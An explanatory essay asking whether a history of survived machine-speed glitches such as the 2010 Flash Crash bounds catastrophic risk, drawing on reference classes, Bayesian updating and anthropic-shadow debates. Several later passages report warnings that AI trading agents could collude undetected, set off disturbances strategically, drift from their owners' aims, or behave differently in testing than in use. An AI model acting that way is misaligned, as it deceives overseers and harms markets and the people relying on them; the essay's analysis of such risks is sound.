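# Can a record of glitches that civilization survived bound the risk of a far worse one?

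## The argument from past glitches

A machine-speed glitch is a failure of interacting automated systems that unfolds faster than people can intervene. Most of the well-known examples come from financial markets, where trading programs react to one another within thousandths of a second, but one could occur wherever software acts on the output of other software. Every machine-speed glitch on record has been a bounded failure, meaning that its damage stopped well short of lasting, civilization-wide harm. Because so many have passed, some people conclude that the next very probably will too, and that a catastrophic one must be unlikely. Whether the record supports that conclusion depends partly on how markets and machines work, and partly on how much small events can reveal about the worst possible one. An insurer faces the same difficulty when judging the worst possible flood from records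 of small ones.

### The Flash Crash and its two readings

Nearly every writer on the subject cites the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010. US share prices were already down that afternoon when, at 2:32 p.m., an automated program began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth $4.1 billion, according to an IT Brew retrospective. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within fractions of a second, passed the contracts among themselves, and prices fell. Two weeks later, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, described the crash to the Senate. Schapiro (2010), in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, testified that the Dow Jones index fell 5.49% in the five minutes to 2:47 p.m., which took its loss on the day to 9.16%, then regained most of the five-minute drop in about a minute and a half and closed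 3.2% down. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) puts the loss at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes; prices rebounded within the half hour. The exchanges then cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, all at prices at least 60% away from the reference price, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*.

Writers disagree about why the fall stopped. The Conversation's *Flash crashes* credits an automatic five-second halt, which gave trading firms time to notice that prices were artificially low and to send in purchases by hand. Frazier (2024), in *Selling Spirals*, also credits human intervention, while others credit the trading programs themselves. The market-wide circuit breaker, which suspends all trading after a large enough fall, played no part because the 9.16% drop was too small to trigger it.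 The explanation affects what to expect next time, because a halt protects only a market that has one, and buyers stop a fall only if they are present and confident that the price is too low.

Jim Simons, the mathematician who founded the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, took the reassuring view within weeks of the 2010 flash crash. The market "came right back", he said in remarks transcribed by The Irrelevant Investor, an investment blog. He contrasted this with the crash of October 1987, when, as he remembered it, there were no buyers and the market took six months to recover. In 2010, he said, the algorithms returned and the trouble was over in ten minutes. Themis Trading, a brokerage that summarised the same talk, reports that Simons called the event a glitch. After a later dislocation in share prices, The Irrelevant Investor argued that since the last two had both recovered quickly,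 a realist should expect such imperfections from time to time and stay invested.

The economist Tyler Cowen stated this view most clearly in *Stop Worrying That AI Will Cause the Market to Crash*, published in Bloomberg Opinion in October 2023. He wrote that the 2010 episode shows "the self-limiting nature of purely 'technical' market crashes". When a price falls for no good reason, traders with good models can profit by spotting the bargain and buying. This argument is stronger than a count of past recoveries because it explains why they happened. But it covers only failures that someone can profit by correcting, and Cowen allows that some future development in AI could change the situation entirely and cause some flash crashes.

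Others take comfort from the safeguards that people added afterwards. Jay Woods, a former floor governor of the New York Stock Exchange, told IT Brew that a one-day fall like that of 1987, when the Dow lost more than 22%, cannot happen again, because a 20% fall in the S&P 500 now closes trading for the day. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute presents AI as a "normal technology" that people can keep under control, similarly cite the Flash Crash as a case in which a new danger led to regulation, including circuit breakers. Their general outlook is optimistic, but they do not cite the market's recovery as a reason for calm, so they do not make the argument from past glitches.

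Hammond and colleagues use the crash as a warning. They class it as a feedback loop, in which selling lowers prices and lower prices prompt more selling. They do not blame the algorithms for starting it, but cite later research which found that high-frequency programs contributed by exploiting temporary imbalances. They worry that competition pushes firms to run programs that act much faster than their overseers, and they expect more instability as fast-moving AI agents, programs that pursue tasks on their own, multiply. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adds that such agents would have more flexible ways of exploiting a disturbance and might even set one off strategically. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) says the crash cost no lives and no human autonomy, but still treats it as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because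 markets spent years handing trading over to fast programs and then collapsed in minutes.

Much of the disagreement is about how alike the automated participants will be. Hammond and colleagues fear that a handful of leading AI models will run a vast number of seemingly different agents, which would then all sell on the same signal. Cowen expects the number of models to grow, because a firm that trades like everyone else sells into panics and loses money to rivals who have worked out its habits. The Bank of England is preparing for the outcome Hammond and colleagues fear. In *Agents of change*, its deputy governor, Breeden (2026), urged central banks to adapt fast, and FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports that the Bank is considering market-wide "kill switches" for faulty trading systems. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) finds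 that with 400 agents, a crash the size of the 2010 one deepens from 9.2% to 17.3%, with no attacker and no compromised agent. A fall of that depth would still be a bounded failure, and under current US rules trading would pause for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 had lost 7% and again at 13%.

### The argument in full

Neither Simons nor Cowen sets out the whole inference, and no one else appears to have done so in print. The version below is therefore a reconstruction, made as strong as the facts allow.

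1. Automated systems have failed at machine speed many times.
2. Every one of those failures stopped before it did lasting, civilization-wide harm.
3. The recorded failures are a fair sample of the failures that such systems produce.
4. The record is long enough that a catastrophic failure, if such failures were at all common, would probably have appeared in it.
5. Future failures will come from the same source as past ones.

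Therefore the chance of a catastrophic failure is small.

Each premise has some support. The Conversation counts thousands of mini flash crashes since 2010, known in the research literature as ultrafast extreme events, as well as larger ones. On December 5, 2018, futures on the S&P 500 fell 2.5% in three minutes and rebounded after a circuit breaker was triggered. Frazier describes an overnight drop of 6% in the British pound in 2016, and a 60% jump in the shares of the ride-hailing company Lyft in 2024, after a typing error in its earnings report led trading programs to buy. All of these episodes ended. Markets also keep unusually full records, and the SEC's investigators could draw on more than 17 million trades in listed shares from a single hour of May 6, 2010. No disaster of this kind has occurred in the sixteen years since then, and the profit motive on which Cowen relies will not disappear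 soon.

The argument is inductive, so its conclusion could be false even if all its premises are true. Inductive arguments can still be reliable. Actuaries can use past house fires to set premiums for future ones because there are many houses, fires are frequent, and next year's houses are much like this year's.

The "small" chance in the conclusion may refer to a single glitch or to all of them together. Suppose the runaway probability, the chance that a given glitch grows into a catastrophe instead of stopping, is 1 in 10,000. Over 10,000 independent glitches, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. So the argument is reassuring only if the runaway probability is much smaller than 1 divided by the number of glitches still to come.

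### What "bounded" can mean

A probability distribution is a list of the possible outcomes and the chance of each. For a fair die, it has six outcomes, each with a chance of one in six. The tail is the part of a distribution that covers the rare, largest losses. If an insurer receives a thousand claims on houses, most will be for leaks and broken windows, and the few for houses that burned to the ground belong to the tail. A tail is heavy when a few such events can account for most of the total loss. Statisticians measure how heavy it is with a single number.

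These terms let us separate three claims that people often conflate when they call losses "bounded". The weakest is that every observed loss was limited. We can see from the record that this is true of machine-speed glitches, but it is also true of any list of past losses, because a finite list always has a largest entry. The list of sudden market failures had a largest entry on May 5, 2010, and the next afternoon a failure that Schapiro called unprecedented in its speed and scope replaced it.

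A stronger claim is that the distribution of losses has a finite maximum, a size that no loss can exceed. This is reassuring only if we know how large the maximum is. A person who pays $40 for a share cannot lose more than $40 on it. But the maximum may be a total loss, and on the day of the Flash Crash, shares of the consulting firm Accenture fell from nearly $40 to one cent before recovering within seconds. Someone who has sold borrowed shares and must buy them back has no such limit, because a price can rise indefinitely. The AI Incident Database's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, which reproduces the regulators' summary, lists trades that afternoon at prices as high as $100,000. Deaths from an accident also have a finite maximum, which is the number of people alive.

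The argument needs the claim that the worst possible glitch would fall short of catastrophe. Woods's point about the 20% rule is a claim of this kind, with a ceiling and a mechanism that enforces it. But the ceiling limits only how far one index can fall in one day. It does not limit the fall on the following morning or apply to markets without such a rule. Peter Atanasoff, a marketing executive and former consultant whom IT Brew interviewed, imagined retailers' AI agents all rushing to order a year's stock from the same suppliers, in a marketplace with no circuit breakers. Woods's confidence also depends little on the number of past crashes, and would be as well founded if there had been only one.

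The fact that small failures greatly outnumber large ones does not show that there is a limit to how large a failure can be. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* argues that the crash was not a fluke and that markets, like earthquakes and avalanches, follow self-organized criticality, in which a system settles by itself into a state where a small disturbance can trigger an extreme effect. If that is right, the same process produces the thousands of harmless crashes and the rare enormous one, so the harmless ones are not evidence that the enormous one cannot happen. Whether markets work this way is open to dispute, but the record of small crashes alone cannot settle it.

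### How far a recovery should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. In symbols,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The probability of a hypothesis after seeing evidence equals the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, times the hypothesis's prior probability, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Suppose that either glitches never run away or each has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so, and that the two hypotheses start at even odds. We then observe 50 glitches, all of which stop. This outcome would be certain if glitches never run away. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, the probability that all 50 stop is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 0.61. The probability of the dangerous hypothesis therefore falls only modestly, from 50% to 0.61 / (1 + 0.61), or about 38%. The single recovery Simons considered would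 lower it to 49.7%, and the two cited in The Irrelevant Investor would lower it to 49.5%.

The same rule explains the warnings. Before May 2010, a sceptic could have doubted that a trillion dollars of market value could vanish within minutes with no economic news to explain it. If the sceptic had been right, the Flash Crash would have had almost no chance of happening, so one event was enough to overturn the doubt. Simons and Hammond et al. can both learn from the crash without contradicting each other, because it is strong evidence that automated systems can fail this way but weak evidence that such failures always stop.

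Premise 1 is secure. Premise 2 is true, but it gives the argument less support if a catastrophe would have left nobody to record it. Premise 3 fails if the people who collect and study incidents miss some kinds of failure. The short record casts doubt on premise 4. A heavy-tailed distribution of losses would too, because a few dozen moderate losses would then be poor evidence about the largest. Premise 5 depends on which past failures are comparable with the one people fear. A stock exchange that can cancel its trades the same evening may be a poor guide to systems that cannot undo their errors so quickly.

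## Choosing which past failures count as comparable

Estimating the chance of a future event from past events requires choosing which past events to count. That set is the reference class, and the estimate is the share of its members that had the outcome in question. But every event belongs to many classes, and the share differs from one class to the next. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Judging the fifth premise, that future failures will come from the same source as past ones, requires addressing this problem.

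### One patient, two frequencies

In *The Logic of Chance*, the Victorian logician John Venn supposes that Madeira harms the health of nine in ten English people who settle there but improves the health of nine in ten people with tuberculosis who do so. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. Even if both counts are correct, the chance that the move will harm him is 90% if his doctor counts English settlers and at most 10% if the doctor counts settlers with tuberculosis.

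Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who held that a probability is a frequency in a long series of cases, addressed such conflicts in *The Theory of Probability* (English edition 1949). He proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, that would be English people with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira, provided that enough of them did. But each detail that makes a class fit better also makes it smaller. The class that best fits next year's failure might be "failures of AI trading agents on exchanges with circuit breakers", which may have no members.

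Many philosophers thought the reference class problem affected only accounts that define probability as frequency. Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that it also affects the main rival accounts, including versions of the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. A degree-of-belief account can avoid the problem by allowing any internally consistent set of beliefs, but then it gives no reason to let probabilities guide action. The Bayesian calculation in the previous section also relied on an unstated choice of reference class, because it treated 50 glitches as 50 trials with the same runaway probability.

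Hájek argues that a single event can have two different probabilities because a probability is always relative to some condition. On this view, "the chance of harm, given that Smith is English" and "the chance of harm, given that Smith has tuberculosis" are different quantities and do not conflict. Hájek concedes that the problem of which one Smith should act on remains.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* offers a partial solution for forecasters who make predictions about many individuals at once. Statistical tools can keep the problem small across the whole batch, though they cannot solve it for any one individual. An insurer with a hundred thousand houses can misjudge many of them and still set sound premiums. But the worst automated failure of the next decade is a single case, and if it is bad enough, forecasting any number of milder failures well will not make up for misjudging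 it.

### Four classes for the next failure

Suppose the AI agents that several banks use to manage their cash all malfunction one morning. The event resembles a flash crash, because programs are reacting to one another's trades. It is also a software outage, an incident involving AI agents, and an industrial accident in the broad sense that a business's equipment has failed and done harm. None of these four classes contains a civilization-wide catastrophe, so the observed frequency of such a catastrophe is zero in each. The classes differ in how far their worst cases went and in what stopped them.

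Flash crashes on exchanges are the most reassuring cases, because prices recovered quickly and the exchanges could undo the worst trades. Software outages are harder to reverse. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update and withdrew it within an hour and a half, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand over the following days. The outage was bounded, but it had no equivalent of the traders who buy after a crash and push prices back up.

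Industrial accidents include cases that no safeguard stopped. The 1984 leak of poison gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and ended only when the tank had largely emptied. Some nuclear accidents also left damage that nobody has been able to reverse. The harm from these failures was limited by the amount of gas in the tank or the number of people living nearby. Anyone who puts the banks' failure in this class has to ask how much harm is possible, which a list of recovered share prices does not show.

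The fourth class is new, and it is not yet settled which events belong in it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), records a speech. Nothing had gone wrong, but the monitor lists the speech because the use of AI trading agents could plausibly lead to serious harm. That is reasonable for a monitor of hazards, but a researcher who divided the number of disasters by the number of entries would be counting a warning as a failure that didn't become a disaster.

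A class that is too wide can also mislead. Suppose a record contains 1,000 serious accidents, one of which was a disaster. If a researcher adds 99,000 trivial outages, such as web pages that failed to load, the frequency of disasters falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, even though nothing has become safer. Some events also fit several classes. In August 2003 a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, and automatic relays then disconnected one power line after another until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity. The blackout counts as both a software outage and an industrial accident, and its final minutes count as a machine-speed glitch.

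### Classes defined by how things ended

In ordinary speech, a glitch is a small fault that passes. Simons used the word for the Flash Crash after the market had recovered, and probably would not have used it if the market had stayed down. If "glitch" means a failure that stopped in time, the frequency of catastrophes among glitches is zero by definition. Recording more glitches would not help us estimate the risk of catastrophe, because a failure that did not stop would be called something else.

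A record of near misses between aircraft contains no collision deaths, because an event in which the aircraft collide is not counted as a near miss. The absence of such deaths is therefore not evidence that near misses are safe.

A record of failures that stopped in time contains no catastrophes, however high the risk was. Estimating how often a failure that starts in a certain way becomes a catastrophe requires a count of every failure that started that way, including those that did not stop. Suppose 10,000 such failures start and 10 become catastrophes. Someone who later collects only the "glitches" finds 9,990 harmless events and no disasters, and reports a rate of zero when the true rate is 1 in 1,000.

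The term "flash crash" partly shares this defect, because most people use it for a sudden fall followed by a quick recovery and call a sudden fall with no recovery simply a crash. The definition of an ultrafast extreme event is better because it does not mention recovery, but it requires the price jump to finish within about two seconds, so it would exclude a fall that continued for an hour.

Defining the class by how failures begin fixes this problem. An observer in the first seconds, who cannot yet know the outcome, should be able to tell whether the event belongs. The definition of a machine-speed glitch comes close to passing this test, since it specifies cause and speed but not damage. Under that definition, premise 2 is a factual claim that a single sufficiently damaging glitch could refute.

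Grouping failures by how they begin requires a careful definition. A class of "crashes that algorithms started" might exclude the Flash Crash, since the algorithms may only have made it worse. A better test is whether automated systems, by reacting to one another, drove the failure in its first minutes.

### A crash that leads to a recession

A market crash that leads to a recession is a hard case for this repair. DWealth News' *Is AI Going to Crash Financial Markets?* groups the 1987 crash, the Flash Crash, the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management and the 2008 financial crisis together, on the grounds that the structure of markets amplified all four. If that is the right class, the record already includes a severe recession as well as the Flash Crash, and past failures look much less harmless.

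The origin rule gives a narrower answer. The 2008 crisis does not count because it grew out of mortgage losses that built up over more than a year, and people made the decisions that mattered. The 1929 crash, which came before the Great Depression, does not count either because it involved no computers. The 1987 crash comes closer. Naked Capitalism's *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (2025) attributes it to portfolio insurance, an early form of algorithmic trading in which a formula told funds to sell more as prices fell, though economists still dispute how much of the fall portfolio insurance caused. The selling lasted all day, which gave people time to step in, though too few did. The 1987 crash therefore meets the definition's requirement for interacting automated rules but not its requirement for speed. No US recession followed until 1990.

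If trading programs set off a fall next year, lenders took fright, and a recession followed, people using an outcome-based definition would group the event with 1929 and 2008, and the record of glitches would still contain no recession. Under the origin rule, the event would count as a glitch from its first minute, whether or not a recession followed. The recession would still be a bounded failure, but it would make the largest loss in the class far bigger than before.

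The rule does not determine how large the loss was. One analyst might count only the fall in share prices, and another might add the whole recession, part of which could have happened anyway. Even the Flash Crash was a far larger loss at its lowest point than at the close. Deciding where an event ends requires a judgement about cause and effect, and a careless analyst can let the outcome influence the record again by ending every event when prices recovered.

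### Whether the process is changing

Even a well-defined class is useful only while the process that produces its members stays much the same. An actuary would stop trusting past fires if builders switched to an untried material. For automated failures a small chance of such a change can outweigh a long record. Suppose that a good record implies a runaway probability of 1 in 100,000 for each failure if the process is unchanged. Suppose also that if it has changed, the record no longer applies and the best guess is 1 in 1,000. With a 10% chance of change, the combined estimate is

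0.9 × 1/100,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/9,200.

More than 90% of that total comes from the 10% chance that the process has changed. Ten times as much past evidence would lower the first figure to 1 in a million, but the total would fall only to about 1 in 9,900.

Several officials argued in 2026 that AI agents are changing the process. In June Breeden told a central bankers' forum in Sintra, Portugal, that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility under stress, especially if their objectives drift from what their owners or the public intended. She said the question for regulators had been whether each firm could use its models well, and now includes whether the whole system can observe and contain what the models do. She also doubted that a person could realistically approve every action an agent takes. *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic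 AI* (Seers, Reuters) described the speech as a possible break with years of assurance that existing rules were enough.

Breeden's remarks on cyberattacks bear on software outages as a reference class. AI is finding so many software flaws that firms must install repairs in a hurry, and she cited the CrowdStrike update as an example of a repair that itself caused disruption. She said authorities should put a higher likelihood on disruption at many firms at once, which amounts to advice not to rely on the historical frequency. In her closing questions, she raised the evidence that some models behave differently in testing than in real use, which would make a model's test results a poor reference class for its later behavior.

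Speaking at the same forum that day, Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) observed in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026) that models already drive much of the trading in shares, currencies and government bonds, and that circuit breakers and similar tools have helped to contain stress there. He worried that the same speed could spread to markets where trading is thinner and less centralised, and where those tools may work less well. If so, the good record comes from fast trading with strong safeguards, and it doesn't show that fast trading would be safe without them.

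Adrian (2026) wrote in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting in parallel to the same information. This bears directly on any class of comparable failures defined by how they started. A coding error usually begins at one firm, and the others can trade against it. If every firm's system reacts to the same news in the same way, fewer buyers are left. Adrian added that firms share a small number of cloud, data and model providers, so one provider's failure could hit many of them at once. He allowed that well-governed AI could make decisions more diverse, which would make such parallel reactions less likely.

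Jonathan Hall is an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system. His 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) examined two ways in which firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability. Global Trading's report of the same title described his warning that "deep trading agents", which work semi-autonomously and which their human colleagues may not fully understand, could collude undetected or worsen volatility. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity provision (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Liquidity is the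 ease with which people can trade without moving the price much, and it requires someone to stand ready to buy. The recoveries that Simons and Cowen found reassuring depended on such buyers.

Hall's committee took up the subject in its own November assessment. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the committee looked at what happens when many agents respond to similar information or interact across different institutions.

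The economist Markus Brunnermeier argues more radically that AI agents break with the past. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference, he says that handing decisions to an AI agent is not just more sophisticated algorithmic trading. Agents can learn how people think, while people may be unable to interpret or predict the agents, and prices then become harder to read. If human traders rescued the market in 2010, as The Conversation holds, a similar rescue becomes harder when nobody can tell a mistaken price from one that reflects something only the machines have detected. Brunnermeier recommends keeping some markets separate so that people can still step in.

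These officials and economists argue from mechanisms, some of them worked out in formal models, and none claims that agents have already caused a market disaster. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026), the adoption of AI itself creates the danger, partly through herding and partly because predictions alter the prices they predict. Under a model like that, a calm record from years of low adoption is weak evidence about a market in which most firms have adopted AI. "AI agents" may also be too broad a class, since Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, found in simulations that the type of algorithm matters.

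### The reply from earlier automation

Sceptics can answer that markets have been through this before, absorbing portfolio insurance in the 1980s and high-frequency trading in the 2000s. Each time, people who had seen a new kind of failure wrote new rules, and the results include the tools Adrian credits with containing stress. Agents are also less widespread than the warnings might suggest. Breeden herself said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Traders interviewed in November called agentic trading "a long way off" because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*).

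This is a good reason to think that the old process still produces most of today's failures, which makes the existing record a fair guide to next month. The record is a weaker guide to the years after agents take over trading, because if agents are a long way off, we won't have a record of how they fail for a long time either. Past cases of automation that markets absorbed are also a reference class, but there are only a handful of them. The first included the worst one-day percentage fall in the Dow's history, and markets introduced circuit breakers only afterwards.

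## Whether having survived biases the record

The second premise of the argument from past glitches, that they all stopped in time, is true, but a glitch that ended civilization would have left nobody to record it. If people can only find a record in which every glitch stopped in time, that record may be weaker evidence than it seems. Philosophers and astronomers have argued for two decades about how much weaker, mostly using asteroids and volcanoes as examples.

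### Samples that have passed a filter

Survivorship bias is the error of treating cases that passed a filter as typical of all cases. The best-known example comes from the Second World War, when the statistician Abraham Wald studied damage to American bombers that had returned from missions. In the usual telling, the bombers had many holes in the wings and fuselage and few in the engines, and officers wanted to armour the parts with the most holes. Wald advised them to armour the engines, because bombers hit there rarely returned.

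Whether a filter misleads depends on how the cases got into the sample. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, imagines a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack in 100 years, but that is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher could have found ten such people even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If the researcher had instead picked ten people at random in their youth and all ten had reached 100, the diet would look very good, even though the medical histories could be the same in both studies.

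Nick Bostrom's *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* gives an example from financial markets. Shares have greatly outperformed bonds over long periods, and a young investor might conclude that they will continue to do so. The investor should first ask whether a selection effect has inflated the recorded returns, because long price histories tend to come from countries whose stock exchanges were not wiped out by war or revolution.

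An observation selection effect is a limit on what anyone can observe that comes from the conditions needed for an observer to exist. It applies here because investigators can study the record only if their civilization survived. Unlike Wald's colleagues, who could count the bombers that failed to return, they cannot count the times their own civilization ended.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, worked out the size of the effect in a deliberately simple model. Take a supervolcanic eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. Let P be the chance that such an eruption happened in some stretch of the past, and Q the chance that humanity survives one. A history has no eruption with probability 1 − P, and an eruption with survivors with probability PQ. People exist to study the past only in these histories,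 so the chance that they find an eruption in it is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Ćirković's example sets P, the chance of an eruption, at 0.5 and Q, the chance that people survive it, at 0.1. Of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 escape the eruption, and people survive on only 50 of the 500 that suffer it. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 1 in 2, or 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković concluded that past occurrences are no guide to the probability of events nobody could survive.

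In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) developed this idea and gave the name "anthropic shadow" to the past catastrophes we could not find in our own history because they would have left no one to find them. They argued that estimating the risk of asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes or nearby exploding stars from observed frequencies systematically understates it. Applied to glitches, the claim is that our clean record might look the same if runaway failures were common and we had been lucky.

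Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had already made this point about cosmic disasters in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* They argued that even if something typically sterilized our part of the universe every 10,000 years, we would still find ourselves on a planet that had escaped. They therefore looked for evidence that our own survival does not bias, such as the other planets of the solar system. Mercury or Neptune could have collapsed into a black hole without necessarily harming anyone here, and neither has. This method fails for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light, because observers would see it only at the moment it destroyed them.

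Tegmark and Bostrom used the age of the Earth to bound the rate of vacuum decay. They reasoned that if such events were frequent, almost all observers would live on planets that formed early, before a collapse arrived. The Earth formed fairly late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such events strike less than once in a billion years. They added that their bound does not in general cover human-made disasters that only new technology makes possible.

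The physicist Adrian Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005) that the inference contains a fundamental error. A planet that faces a constant risk from the day it forms has the same chance of lasting five billion years whether it formed early or late, so its formation date carries no information about the risk. The calculation works only if the catastrophe is as effective at preventing planets from forming as at destroying them afterwards. That might be true of vacuum decay, but it is not true of asteroid impacts, which can only happen once a planet exists.

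An earlier paper by Kent, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, considered evidence that does not depend on our own survival. Some physicists had asked whether a particle accelerator might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched. Cosmic rays have bombarded the Moon for billions of years, so if strangelets were almost sure to be dangerous, the Moon would almost certainly be gone. But on the most conservative calculations, if the probability of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival therefore rules out a large danger but not a small one, even though no observer had to live there.

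### Jack, Jill and the barking dog

Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that the shadow makes no difference to an estimate of risk. People should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, and it does not matter in itself that they could hardly have had any other. In one of his examples, Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. Ordinarily, her catch gives her no reason to think the pond lacks small fish. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the holes themselves are good evidence that there are no small ones, even though she still could not have caught one.

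The main argument concerns a simplified Earth with one inhabitant per generation. Before each generation there is a chance P of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with chance Q. Jack belongs to the nth generation, knows Q and wants to estimate P. The geological record contains eruptions before a fraction f of the generations so far, all of which life survived. Thomas holds that if n is large, Jack should be confident that P is close to f, just as someone who has flipped a coin many times should be confident that its chance of heads is close to the observed frequency. He argues for this by starting with the coin case and changing one feature at a time until it matches Jack's.

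Jacob, who is bored at home, flips a coin n times, and a fraction f of the flips land heads. That result is most probable if the coin's chance of heads is f, and the longer the run, the faster the probability falls away on either side. Now Jacob has a dog, Gemma, who barks at each head with a known probability 1 − q. Gemma happens to stay silent throughout. There were fn heads, so the probability of silence was q multiplied by itself fn times. The probability of everything Jacob has observed, for any candidate value of P, is therefore

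Pr(F = f and no bark | P) = Pr(F = f | P) × q^(fn).

The second factor does not contain P. With 10 heads and q = 0.9, the dog had a 35% chance of staying silent whether the coin was fair or badly biased. The factor scales the likelihood of every value of P by the same amount, which leaves their relative likelihoods unchanged, so Jacob can ignore the dog. Likewise, once we know the number of eruptions, we can ignore the survival of life on Earth.

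The next case is Jill, who studies the Earth from Mars, where nobody is at risk. An eruption corresponds to a head and a fatal eruption to a bark. Jill could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, so nothing is in shadow for her, and she should estimate P as Jacob does. Jack has the same geological facts as Jill. The only relevant difference is that one of them knows "I am Jack" and the other knows "I am Jill". Since both exist, those two possibilities are equally likely whatever P is, so knowing which is true cannot shift the estimate, and Jack should agree with Jill.

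Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5. A survivor who already knew that P was 1/2 should expect to find eruptions before only 1 generation in 11. But Jack has to infer the rate from the record, and long survival is strong evidence that the rate is low. With three eruptions in 30 generations and Q = 0.1, we can compare P = 1/2 with P = 1/11. Among survivors, three eruptions are about 77 times as likely if P is 1/2, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But surviving all 30 generations is nearly five million times as likely if P is 1/11. Together, these favour P = 1/11 by about 61,500 to 1, exactly the ratio that three heads in 30 coin flips would give if P were the chance of heads.

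Thomas finds the same omission in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019). They assume a constant yearly extinction rate μ from natural causes, so the probability that humanity lasts 200,000 years is e^(−200,000μ). Our survival so far then supports a rate of 1 in 100 million a year about a million times as strongly as it supports 7 in 100,000. They also test for a possible selection effect: a species may need a very long time to produce members who can study its past, in which case anyone who does so will find a long past however high the extinction rate. In the extreme case, where humans reached that stage only just now, correcting for this effect removes all the evidence from survival.

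The correction takes it as given that humans at some point became able to study their past. But they had to survive to reach that point, which is evidence of a low rate. We also know that they have already reached it. When Thomas includes both facts in the likelihood, the result is the original e^(−200,000μ) times the chance that a species that has lasted this long has developed observers. That chance does not depend on μ, so the first estimate stands. Thomas makes the same change to Tegmark and Bostrom's model, which raises their 95% bound on the typical time between vacuum decays from 2.5 to about 4.5 billion years.

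### The assumption about known chances

The step from the dog to the Martian relies on the principle that someone who knows a coin's chance of heads is P, and has no special information about how it will land, should have a credence, or degree of belief, of P in heads. This principle becomes questionable when the outcome affects how many people will exist, as when an eruption could end a species.

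Suppose Jacob has amnesia so deep that he does not know which person he is, and a coin toss decides whether the world contains 10 people or 100. Learning "I am Jacob" is about ten times as probable in the small world, so it shifts his belief toward that world. His credence in heads can therefore match the coin's chance before he learns who he is or afterwards, but not both. Thomas chooses afterwards, because people ordinarily know who they are when they reason about chances, and does not worry about what Jacob should think while he has amnesia.

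Most people who reject that choice accept some version of the self-sampling assumption, which is that you should reason as though you were randomly selected from all the observers in a reference class. This leads to the doomsday argument, that humanity probably has a short future because we would be unusually early in a long one. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends a version of this argument and concludes that the annual risk of global catastrophe exceeds 0.2%. Someone who reasons this way can know the physical chance of a disaster and still not know how strongly to expect it. The main rival is the self-indication assumption, under which your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. It cancels the doomsday argument, but it also makes a universe with many observers seem likely before anyone has looked.

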